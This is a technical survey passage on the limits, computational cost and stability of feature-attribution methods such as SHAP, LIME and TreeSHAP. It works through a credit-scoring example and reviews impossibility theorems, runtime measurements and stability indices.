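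Exactly one division satisfies all four axioms, and the two-feature example shows why. The 0.40 splits into 0.10 that missed payments add at any level of debt and 0.30 that appears only when both features are high. Debt adds nothing to the 0.10, so missed payments must receive all of it. The two features contribute equally to the 0.30, so each must receive 0.15. Additivity then gives totals of 0.25 for missed payments and 0.15 for debt. Any payoff can be split into amounts that each appear only when all the features in a particular group are present, so the axioms always determine a single division.

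The axioms do not determine which payoff to use. When the background row changed to a customer with the applicant's own level of debt, the Shapley values became 0.40 and 0, and those values satisfy the axioms equally well. The equal split of the 0.30 joint effect comes from symmetry, which is a reasonable rule for paying people who contributed equally, but nothing in the model assigns half of that effect to debt.

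Debt's Shapley value may not answer the applicant's question. If he reduced his debt to the ordinary level, his estimate would fall by 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60, which is twice debt's Shapley value. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, trace such mismatches partly to the efficiency axiom, which they call completeness. A complete method must divide a fixed total among the features, and a feature's share need not equal the effect of changing that feature.

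### Attributions that guarantee no more than guessing

The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. They call a method linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem covers SHAP, which has both properties, but not LIME, which is not complete.

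Suppose the applicant wants to know whether slightly more debt would raise or lower his estimated risk. He sees the attributions and nothing else about the model, and he needs a rule for choosing an answer, such as "a positive attribution means that more debt raises the risk". Bilodeau and colleagues judge such a rule by two probabilities. Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts the first answer when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule rejects the first answer when the second is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For every possible rule,

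specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 and 0.5, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the background data lies outside the range he is asking about. One background row can be enough. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that follow either answer near the applicant and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Decision trees produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands.

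A model that uses only debt shows how the proof works. Completeness requires debt's attribution to equal the applicant's output minus the average output over the background data. If these are 0.60 and 0.40, the attribution is 0.20. Near the applicant's level of debt, one model's output might rise with debt while another's falls. Adjusting each model's outputs at distant levels of debt can give both an average of 0.40. Both models then assign debt an attribution of 0.20, although more debt would hurt the applicant under one and help him under the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any attribution and any local behaviour.

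This is a worst-case result. It does not show that SHAP is misleading for most models, and for a linear model SHAP gives the right direction. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance, using the simple family of models a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. For a suitable background, the sign of any complete and linear attribution disagreed with the sign of the model's slope at x = 1 in 25 to 50 percent of cases.

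They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of which contained credit applications. To find the correct answers, they took 20 test records per dataset and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP performed close to chance, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying features to which the output was unusually sensitive. LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. However, this version of LIME drew its perturbations close to the record, whereas the standard tabular software draws them from across the whole dataset, so users of that software cannot assume the same success.

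People do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. But positive and negative effects can cancel in an average, so a model can be highly sensitive to a feature with a Shapley value of zero.

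### Answering a specified question with direct queries

The same model may be easy to question directly. If the applicant asks whether the lender would accept him with a smaller loan, the lender can change the loan amount, run the model once and read off the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for a harder question, whether the output responds at all to changes in a feature within a distance δ. Let ε be the smallest change in output that matters, and let L be the fastest rate at which the output can change. A test that tries n random values within the range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability of at least

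1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92 percent probability. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent requires roughly 20,000 queries.

The guarantee depends on knowing L, which the lender may not know for a black box. A decision tree has no finite L, because its output can jump by any amount at a cut-off. Even so, every query returns a fact about the model, whereas an attribution combines many outputs into one number. But in a production system, somebody has to specify the question in advance. A chart of attributions seems to answer any question, so it is convenient for exploration but easy to misread in a letter to an applicant.

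### When exact Shapley values are intractable

Even a user who wants the Shapley division may be unable to compute it exactly. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) studied which models allow a program to compute exact SHAP values in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. They found that several common cases are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to certain difficult puzzles. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem.

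When the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. To get SHAP values from averages when the features are on-off, Van den Broeck and colleagues calculate the average several times under slightly shifted probabilities. This gives a set of linear equations whose solution contains the sums used in the Shapley formula.

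When features are independent, SHAP values are tractable for models whose average output is easy to compute. For a linear model, the average is the output at the average record. For a decision tree, it is the sum of each leaf's output multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf, and random forests and boosted trees are sums of such trees. SHAP values are #P-hard for logistic regression, even though it is one of the simplest models in common use. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to obtain a probability. A program that could quickly average that curve over all combinations of features could also count the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals, which is a known hard problem. SHAP values are also hard to compute for neural networks built from the same curve.

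A lender using logistic regression can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the inputs and therefore linear. Staff would then have to read attributions in log-odds, which are less familiar than percentage points.

Dependent features make SHAP values harder to compute if absent features take values that fit the ones present, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the computation is hard even when the features are related only through one common cause and the model just returns the value of one feature. It is also #P-hard when the rows of a dataset serve as the distribution, although finding the average output then takes only one pass through the rows. That result includes decision trees, so TreeSHAP cannot be both exact and fast under Lundberg and Lee's definition.

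These results describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of features. A loan file with 12 features has only 4,096 subsets of features, so a program can try them all. With hundreds of features, an exact calculation is usually impractical, and the lender must use an approximation or a model whose structure makes the exact calculation easy.

### What LIME recovers, and how it can hide a feature

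LIME is not based on axioms, but its output for a simple model can still be derived mathematically. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) does this for linear models f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. It keeps the bins used in LIME's tabular software but simplifies other steps, drawing perturbed records from a normal distribution and weighting them by Euclidean distance from the original record.

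On average, each feature's weight is proportional to its coefficient in the model, so a feature that the model ignores receives zero weight apart from sampling noise. This noise shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of perturbed records, so a lender can make repeated runs agree more closely by querying the model more times. Garreau and von Luxburg later showed the same for ignored features in a more general analysis of tabular LIME.

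However, the constant of proportionality differs between features. In one experiment, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features were unused. The model depends equally on x₁ and x₂, but LIME gave them average weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ disappeared while x₁ kept a clear weight. More queries cannot correct this, because they only bring the weight of x₂ closer to zero, which is the wrong value.

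The feature disappears because LIME codes it only as inside or outside the applicant's bin. For a linear model, a feature's weight depends on the difference between its average value inside the bin and its average outside, with closer records counting more. Suppose that customers owe £8,000 on average, that the applicant owes £11,000 and that his bin runs from £8,000 to £12,000. The weighted records centre between £8,000 and £11,000, depending on the kernel width. At one width they centre on £10,000, the middle of the bin. The average debt inside the bin and the average outside it are then both £10,000, so LIME gives debt a weight of zero, even if every additional pound raises the estimated risk.

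The cancellation is exact only at particular widths, but nearby widths also make the feature look unimportant. Since every feature has its own bins, no single width avoids this problem for all of them. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the applicant generally differs from the model's, even though the model is linear, because the surrogate's only inputs are the bins a record falls in.

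Less is certain about complex models. For one nonlinear model of house prices, LIME's weights roughly followed the model's slopes, as the theory for linear models would suggest. But *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that LIME is poor at identifying locally important features when a model follows different rules in different regions of the input space. A scorecard with separate rules for new and existing customers would be one such model.

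### When a local explanation constrains the model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced it. They start with everything the recipient already knows, for example, that a lender uses decision trees with at most three levels of splits. They then compare the models that would give a loan applicant the prediction he received with the models that would give him both that prediction and the explanation.

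An explanation is informative in their sense if the second set of models, those that agree with the explanation, is less flexible than the first. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity. One draws n random records, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds how closely the best model in the set can match the labels, averaging over many draws. If the second set can match random labels as well as the first, the explanation has not restricted how the lender might treat those n other applicants.

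The table gives their main results. An anchor is a rule such as "income above £50,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of matching records that receive the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the model at the applicant's record | All differentiable models | Models whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
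| SHAP values | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Some record with a different decision | Decision trees of unlimited depth, all differentiable models | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Nearest record with a different decision | | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous models |

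SHAP fails for deep trees because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for records that share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. A deep enough tree can surround each of the other n applicants with a tiny leaf that contains no such record, so it can give them any output without changing the first applicant's explanation. A shallow tree doesn't have enough leaves to do this. The proof assumes continuous data, where exact matches practically never occur. In real loan data, many applicants have the same number of missed payments, so the result does not apply directly.

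Correlated features cause a separate problem because SHAP also uses the model's outputs for records that match no real customer. Günther and colleagues prove that when two features are always equal, SHAP values can be uninformative even for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid.

Nearest counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions succeed because they describe the model's decisions across a whole region. Every record closer to the applicant than the nearest record with a different decision must receive the applicant's decision. Practical counterfactual programs search for a nearby record but do not guarantee that it is the nearest, so their results belong in the weaker row of the table.

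The developer can also supply the missing information. Günther and colleagues suggest disclosing a limit on the model's complexity, or how quickly explanations can change within a given distance of the applicant. They prove that the second disclosure makes slopes informative for all models with limited slopes. But a method that only queries the model cannot confirm either disclosure for an arbitrary black box, because the model could behave differently between the queried inputs, so someone with access to the model's structure has to confirm it.

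Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This conclusion is too strong for some uses. An applicant can learn for certain from an ordinary counterfactual that the model would have accepted one particular altered application, even though the counterfactual may not constrain how the lender treats other people. If a model adds up one curve per feature, SHAP recovers exactly how far each curve lies above or below its average at the applicant's values. This explanation still counts as uninformative under the theorem when the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because it shows nothing about the curves at other values.

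Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation should concern only the decision at hand. They reply that no formal framework can judge an explanation method if it treats every explanation in isolation, and that the methods already use the model's behaviour on other records. This is a good reason for an auditor to use their standard, since she wants to know how the lender treats people in general, but the applicant needs a true answer about his own file.

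### Using an interpretable model instead

One response to these results is to replace black boxes with models that people can read, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for high-stakes decisions. As Leonelli (2026) summarises her argument in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and they carry no formal guarantee of accountability. Also, if a surrogate matched a lender's model everywhere, the lender could use it in place of the model, and if it doesn't, it is wrong about how the model treats some applicants.

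Leonelli adds that an applicant who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation that a separate procedure produced. With a readable scorecard, the applicant can point to the rule that led to the rejection and argue that it is unfair or that the lender applied it to an incorrect figure. A counterfactual is less open to this criticism because it is based on an actual output of the model, but it doesn't reveal the rule either.

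One reply to Rudin is that the person who needs the explanation often did not choose the model. A lender may buy a credit score from a company that does not disclose its formula, or may already use a model that will take a year to replace. Advice to build a readable model does not help the staff who must handle applications now, and querying the current model may be their only way to investigate it. This justifies model-agnostic methods as a stopgap, but the lender should still ask for a readable model when it next signs a contract.

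Another reply is that some tasks need complex models. Leonelli argues that when Rudin wrote, organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box, but large language models have since removed this choice in many fields because no decision tree can perform the same tasks. He proposes an alternative to post-hoc explanation, in which a language model extracts facts from documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilistic relationships, is used to draw inferences from them. For a benefits claim, experts would specify in advance how employment, income and residency affect eligibility. Leonelli acknowledges that reliably translating language into the network's variables is still an unsolved problem.

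Needing a complex model also does not make its explanations reliable. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, attributions did worst on images, where interpretable models are least able to compete with complex ones. In the theorems of Günther and colleagues, the guarantees disappear as the class of possible models grows. A hospital may have good reason to use a neural network on X-rays, but it should rely more on tests of the network's accuracy than on attributions for single patients.

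The remaining objection to readable models is that they predict less well. An explainable boosting machine is the natural way to test this on a loan file. It adds up one curve per feature, learned from many small decision trees, and can include terms for selected pairs of features. Staff can read each contribution directly from the curves, so the explanation is exact and needs no background data or perturbed records.

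In the two-feature example, such a model loses accuracy if it has only one curve per feature. If the four combinations of missed payments and debt are equally common, the best model of this kind predicts 0.825 for the applicant instead of 0.90, and 0.425 for the ordinary customer instead of 0.50. Adding a term for the pair removes both errors and shows the joint effect of 0.30 as a separate entry, which an attribution cannot do. A black box is then more accurate only if the outcome depends on pairs that the readable model left out or on combinations of three or more features, and if the lender has enough data to learn them.

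No theorem determines how large that advantage is for a given set of loans. The lender can measure it by training both models on the same past loans and comparing their errors on later ones. If the difference is small, the lender gains little by using a black box and accepting explanations that may be wrong.

Some limits apply even to readable models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that every pair of features is ordered. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on them in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between models. The problem is severe for the lasso, which produces a readable linear model but may keep one of two similar features and drop the other, making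 the ratio of their attributions infinite. A lender whose files record both annual income and monthly salary could retrain a readable model and find that the more important of the two had changed. To keep its reports both faithful and stable, the lender would have to leave the pair unranked, for example by giving one figure for both.

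## Measured running time and cost

A lender that keeps its black box pays for explanations mainly in calls to the model. To a first approximation,

time per explanation = number of calls × time per call + the method's own computation.

Computing exact Shapley values for 20 features requires evaluating all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, with one model call per background row for each subset. With 100 background rows, explaining one applicant's prediction takes 104,857,600 calls, or about 29 hours if they run sequentially at a millisecond each. With 12 features, the same calculation takes 409,600 calls and just under seven minutes.

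Sampling reduces the number of model calls to whatever the operator chooses. At LIME's default of 5,000 calls per explanation, explaining one million decisions takes five billion calls, while making the decisions takes one million. Five billion calls take 58 days at a millisecond each, and almost 16 years at a tenth of a second each. Kernel SHAP's total is the number of sampled subsets multiplied by the number of background rows, so 2,000 subsets and 100 rows require 200,000 calls per explanation, 40 times LIME's default. Using ten rows would cut this to 20,000, but the explanation would then depend more on which rows the lender picked. Research on faster methods usually counts subset evaluations, so a lender with 100 background rows must multiply those figures by 100 to get the number of calls.

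### Measured times on tables of data

*Interpretability* (Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, 2017) describes a prototype that used LIME to explain why particular cable customers were likely to cancel. The model combined a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network. With 20 features, an explanation took about 0.1 seconds on an ordinary PC, quick enough for staff to change a customer's details on screen and see the explanation update. On another company's data, with 100 features, an explanation took 1 second. At the standard setting of 5,000 perturbations, 0.1 seconds per explanation is about 20 microseconds per perturbation. A million explanations would take one PC about 28 hours at the faster speed and nearly 12 days at the slower one.

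Rawal and colleagues published newer timings in 2026, measured on a MacBook with an Apple M4 Pro processor. The table shows their totals divided by the number of explanations.

| Data | Model | SHAP, seconds each | LIME, seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product rankings | Random forest | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 0.29 | 1.34 |
| Home equity loans | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.29 |
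| Home equity loans | Neural network | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Adult income | Neural network | 0.05 | 0.20 |

For the home equity network, a million SHAP explanations would take about 15 hours on this laptop, and a million LIME explanations nearly six days. But for the random forest, SHAP was 13 times slower than LIME, so neither method is faster in general. The LIME figures in the last four rows are also extrapolations. Rawal and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 perturbations on those models and multiplied the times by five, which overstates the running time if part of it does not depend on the number of perturbations.

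These timings show that small models on tabular data can be explained in a practical amount of time. They do not show how good the explanations were, because Rawal and colleagues report no estimation error for SHAP or LIME on these data. The SHAP column may not describe Kernel SHAP, since they do not state which of the SHAP library's algorithms they used. Sampling less makes an explanation faster but can increase its error, so a buyer comparing products needs to know the error as well as the model, the hardware and the number of features.

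### What TreeSHAP gains from the model's structure

If the lender's model consists of decision trees, TreeSHAP can calculate exact Shapley values without trying every subset of features. It works on one leaf at a time. A leaf is an end point of a tree, and a record reaches it only by passing every test on the way.

Take one applicant, one background row and one leaf with output w. Suppose that a of the features on the path pass their tests only with the applicant's values, and b of them only with the background row's values. A mixed record reaches the leaf only if it takes the first group from the applicant and the second from the background. Averaging over all the orders in which features can be added gives

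each feature in the first group: w · (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!

each feature in the second group: −w · a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Features that pass with either value receive nothing from this leaf. If any feature passes with neither value, no mixed record can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.

The lender's two-feature model is a tree with three leaves. The calculation for the applicant and the ordinary customer is as follows.

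| Leaf | Output | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few missed payments | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Many missed payments, ordinary debt | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Many missed payments, high debt | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The totals match the earlier Shapley values. The work grows with the number of leaves and background rows, but it doesn't double with every extra feature. For a model with 500 trees of 32 leaves each and 100 background rows, TreeSHAP makes 1.6 million leaf calculations per applicant. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 sampled subsets sends 200,000 records through all 500 trees, which is 100 million passes, and produces an estimate. Trying every subset of 20 features would take 52 billion passes. A leaf calculation and a pass through a tree take different amounts of work, so these counts show only roughly how much work TreeSHAP saves.

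TreeSHAP also gives the same answer each time for the same model, applicant and background rows, whereas Kernel SHAP's answer varies with the subsets it samples. Another version of TreeSHAP uses the training record counts stored in the tree instead of background rows. Both calculations are exact, but their values can differ, so a lender's explanations may change if it switches versions.

More recent methods also use this structure. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) replaces the sum over subsets with a numerical integral evaluated at a limited number of points. Operators can use an error bound to calculate in advance how many points a given accuracy requires. The paper's timing tests compare methods on the same model, inputs and definition of the Shapley value, so the methods differ only in accuracy and running time. But most of the reported times exclude converting the model and setting up the explainer,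 so a service that repeats those steps for each request would be slower.

Explanation methods that use a model's structure work only on certain kinds of model. Cloudera could not use TreeSHAP on its mixed model, because two of the model's three parts were not trees. If the lender later replaces its trees with a neural network, its explanation code will stop working. This limitation is easier to accept in production than in exploration, where analysts may try a new kind of model every week. Boosted trees also usually add up to log-odds, so their attributions are in log-odds unless the software converts them.

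### Sampling more efficiently

When the model's structure is unavailable, better sampling can still reduce the number of calls. One widely used improvement, paired sampling, evaluates each subset together with its complement, which contains all the other features. In the two-feature example, the Shapley values sum to 0.40, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither. They differ by 0.10, the gap between the output with missed payments alone and the output with debt alone. The values are therefore 0.25 and 0.15. Adding 0.05 to both single-feature outputs would leave the Shapley values unchanged.

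The same holds for any number of features. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, split the output v into two parts and use only the first:

v_odd(S) = ½ [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ].

The even part has the same value for a subset and its complement, so it cannot affect the Shapley values. An estimator can therefore save computation by modeling only the odd part.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) applies this idea by fitting a surrogate that includes combinations of features as well as single ones. With 10,000 samples and roughly 1,000 combinations, its mean squared error was at least six times lower than the same kind of method achieved without combinations, and 62 times lower on one cancer task. Because the errors are squared, a sixfold reduction makes a typical error about 2.4 times smaller. The richer surrogate also takes longer to fit and needs a larger sample,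 which may not be worthwhile for a lender that needs only a rough ranking of the top few features.

The number of model evaluations per sample also affects comparisons between methods. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares paired sampling in Kernel SHAP with a version that adds features one by one in a random order. The second version's estimates varied less for the same number of samples, but each of its samples requires two evaluations per feature, or 20 in the ten-feature example. According to the paper, Kernel SHAP is preferable when model calls account for most of the computation.

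Other estimators choose each new subset based on the results so far. ShapleyOG, by Rundel and colleagues, fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the outputs and evaluates the pair of subsets that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier method of this kind could take hours or days because it refitted its model after every evaluation. ShapleyOG refits only occasionally, which reduces this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. In the same total time, it achieved a lower average error than the best non-adaptive methods when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. At that speed, 3,000 evaluations take at least five minutes, so the advantage applies to overnight work but not to a loan officer waiting at a screen. Waiting for earlier results also limits how many calls ShapleyOG can send at once.

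*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports running times under the assumption that each model call takes 0, 1, 10 or 100 milliseconds. Its method, ProxySHAP, was clearly faster than a rival when calls took no time, but the gap narrowed as calls became slower and took up most of the running time. A lender with a small scorecard would therefore do better with a method that does little computation of its own, while one with a large neural network would do better with a method that needs few calls.

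In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) explain predictions about business processes, such as how a case will end, by using simulations of similar event sequences as perturbations. Each simulated sequence needs one prediction, but the method also compares the sequences with one another, so its own computation can grow faster than the number of predictions. Yaacov et al. report more stable and concise explanations than LIME and SHAP at competitive speed on 22 datasets. The method needs a realistic simulator of the process, which the company must supply or learn from its records.

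### Doing the work at another time

Batching sends many perturbations to the model in one request. This suits processors that handle thousands of records at once, which is how a PC in 2017 could process 5,000 perturbations in a tenth of a second. Batching does not reduce the number of predictions, so it saves little money if a supplier charges for each one. Large batches also need more memory and can delay ordinary predictions on the same machine.

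Precomputation means producing explanations before anyone asks for them. The lender could explain its existing customers' scores overnight and display the explanations without delay the next day. Most of this work is wasted if few people look at the explanations, and a stored explanation becomes wrong when the customer's record or the model changes. Precomputation does not help with an applicant whose file did not exist the night before.

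Producing explanations after the decision avoids the waste, because the lender can explain only the decisions that need it. If the lender refuses 10 percent of a million applicants and explains only the refusals, at 5,000 model calls per explanation, it makes 500 million calls instead of five billion. Explanations for refusal letters can wait until the evening, when the machines are idle, but a fraud analyst deciding whether to release a payment usually needs one sooner. The lender must also keep the exact version of the model, the applicant's record and the background rows, or the letter may explain a model that did not make the decision.

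Learned explainers need calls to the lender's model only to prepare their training data. The lender calculates explanations for a sample of applicants with a method that makes many calls, then trains a second model to predict the explanation from the applicant's file. With 2,000 training examples at 5,000 calls each, this takes ten million calls. The next million explanations need no calls to the lender's model. But each explanation is now a prediction, and an applicant unlike those in the sample may receive a poor one without warning. To find out how often this happens, the lender would have to recalculate some explanations with the original method. It would also have to retrain the explainer whenever it changed its model.

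### The Rule of Thumb method

Rawal and colleagues go further and make no new calls even for training. Their Rule of Thumb method starts with records and the predictions that the model has already made for them. It fits one additive model to all of them:

C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) ), summing over any subset of the features.

Here C(x) is the original model's prediction, G is a starting value and fⱼ is a function of feature j alone. F converts the sum into a probability for classification and leaves it unchanged for regression. Training uses dropout, which hides a random selection of features at each step, so that the sum gives a reasonable estimate whichever features are known. The explanation for a new applicant is then the set of values fⱼ(xⱼ), which take almost no time to look up.

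On the home equity network, fitting took 0.65 seconds and all 7,896 explanations were ready after 0.77 seconds, against 414 seconds for SHAP. Another test used a language model that predicts whether Indian courts will accept an appeal. Without a graphics processor, the first Rule of Thumb explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rawal and colleagues conclude that Rule of Thumb can produce 13 million further explanations in the time SHAP takes to produce one more, but that ratio leaves out the fitting time. For the 101 cases they explained, SHAP's average implies a total of about 37 hours, against 19 minutes for Rule of Thumb, a ratio of about 115. This test used the SHAP library's partition explainer for text, not Kernel SHAP.

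The evaluation compared the explanations with passages that law students had marked as important to the judgments. The score is the probability that a marked passage ranks above an unmarked one, with longer passages counting for more. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, LIME 0.62 and random values 0.47. The small lead over SHAP does not establish that Rule of Thumb describes the model more accurately, because the students were explaining the courts' decisions and the model may have reached the same outcomes for other reasons. Rule of Thumb used numerical representations of the text from inside the model it was explaining, which an outsider would not have. In a second test, on film reviews that GPT-4.1-nano had classified through an API, it used representations from a separate model and scored 0.72, against 0.50 for random values.

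Rule of Thumb is faster than LIME and SHAP because it measures how well a feature's value predicts the model's output, while they measure how the output responds to altered inputs. Suppose again that the lender's model uses missed payments and ignores debt, that the two always rise together, and that an applicant scores 0.90 against an average of 0.70. If training minimises squared error and hides each feature half the time, Rule of Thumb assigns about 0.13 to each feature, even though the model ignores debt. The two values add up to about 0.27, more than the actual gap of 0.20.

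An auditor who has only a company's past decisions may find this useful, since it shows which facts are associated with refusals and uses no impossible records. But it could seriously mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change.

### Language models behind an API

To explain a language model's output, a program can delete words, as LIME does, or replace them with a neutral marker, and then measure how the output changes. It can do the same with sentences or passages. For classification, it usually measures the change in the model's score for the original class. For a written answer, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures how improbable the model's original answer becomes when parts of the input are missing. Both measurements require the model's supplier to return scores or probabilities. Some suppliers return only text, and if the answer is just "yes" or "no",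 most small deletions appear to have no effect.

Rawal and colleagues report that, by default, SHAP needs 500 additional model calls to explain one prediction and LIME needs 5,000. At a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent per call, a million predictions would cost $100, but explaining them would cost $50,000 with SHAP and $500,000 with LIME. Rawal and colleagues considered both methods infeasible for their 1,600 film reviews, but at the same hypothetical price, explaining all the reviews would cost $80 with SHAP and $800 with LIME, which is affordable for a single study. The methods become impractical when a company explains every prediction, the model costs much more per call, or the supplier limits the rate of requests.

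Explaining a model takes more calls when its outputs are random. If a model answers "yes" to a shortened text 70 percent of the time, estimating that percentage with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 84 repetitions, or 42,000 calls for 500 perturbations. A regression needs fewer repetitions because it pools the noise across perturbations, but it still needs more calls than it would for a model with stable outputs. Setting the model to choose its most probable answer removes most of the randomness, but the explanation then describes the model under that setting, which may not be the one customers use.

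Words also work in combination, as "not" and "bad" do, and a text of 100 words contains more than 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (2025) avoids checking every combination by assuming that only a few matter. It uses methods from the theory of error-correcting codes to choose a fixed set of masking patterns, so that the important combinations can be recovered from the model's outputs. Butler and colleagues estimate that it needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features and combinations of up to five. The method can fail if many combinations matter.

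Butler and colleagues observed that important combinations of features usually contain smaller important ones. Their ProxySPEX method uses this pattern to reduce model calls to about a tenth.

1. The program masks random selections of words and records the model's outputs.
2. It trains boosted decision trees to predict the output from which words are present.
3. It extracts the combinations of words that affect the trees' predictions and keeps the strongest, about 200 in their tests.
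4. It may refit the strength of each combination to the recorded outputs if this improves the predictions.

The trees take less computation to run than the language model they approximate, and a program can use their structure to calculate Shapley values and other attributions without calling the model again. Running time fell by less than the number of calls did, because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX on a small text classifier and five times faster on a larger model for images and captions. If the trees approximate the language model poorly, the combinations may not reflect its behaviour. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that this happens when combinations matter but their smaller parts do not.

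The tested budgets ranged from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n calls for a text with n parts. A 512-word review therefore takes between 9,216 and 36,864 calls, which cost between $0.92 and $3.69 at a hundredth of a cent each. Dividing a document into 64 sentences reduces this to between 768 and 3,072 calls, or at most 31 cents, but the explanation can then only point to whole sentences. That may be enough for a caseworker who needs to find the relevant passage, and it may even be easier to use, since *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that complex combinations of words are hard even for researchers to interpret.

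## Experiments on stability, agreement and fidelity

Researchers test whether explanations are reliable by repeating a run on the same input, comparing explanations of nearly identical inputs, applying several methods to one prediction, or checking an explanation against known model behaviour. A method can do well on one test and badly on another, so calling it "stable" means little without saying which test it passed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) adds that explanations can change when the model or the method's settings are altered.

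### Repeating a run on the same input

LIME draws new perturbations each time it runs, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed an early pair of stability measures in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, with credit scoring as their case study. They warn that analysts often run LIME once, accept the result and never find out that a second run would have differed.

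Their Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether repeated runs select the same features. If each run lists p features,

VSI = the average, over all pairs of runs, of (number of features in both lists) / p.

Suppose two runs list missed payments, debt and income, and a third lists missed payments, debt and age. One pair matches completely and the other two pairs share two of three features, so VSI is 0.78. A companion measure, the Coefficients Stability Index, tests whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs.

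VSI does not account for the order or sign of the features, and it rises with the length of the lists. Two random selections of 6 features out of 12 share 3 on average, which gives a VSI of 0.5. VSI also does not measure accuracy. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment with two equally important features, more perturbations would make repeated runs agree more closely, but the weights they agreed on would be wrongly unequal.

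Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which perturbations the software draws, makes every run identical but does not reduce the sampling error. Suppose that over many runs LIME gives missed payments an average weight of 0.25 and debt 0.20, and that each weight varies independently around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 24 percent of runs would then rank debt first. If the lender fixes a seed that produces one of those runs, it gets that ranking every time, with a perfect VSI. Averaging 25 runs with different seeds would reduce the chance of that ranking to about 2 in 10,000. A fixed seed is useful for reproducing the explanation in an old letter, but the lender should measure the variation between seeds first.

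Some instability comes from having many features. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a boosted-tree credit model with 100 variables, almost all the features received similarly low weights. LIME weights the perturbed records by distance before it selects features, and with so many variables, the records are almost equally distant from the applicant. Visani and colleagues advise reducing the number of variables before training the model.

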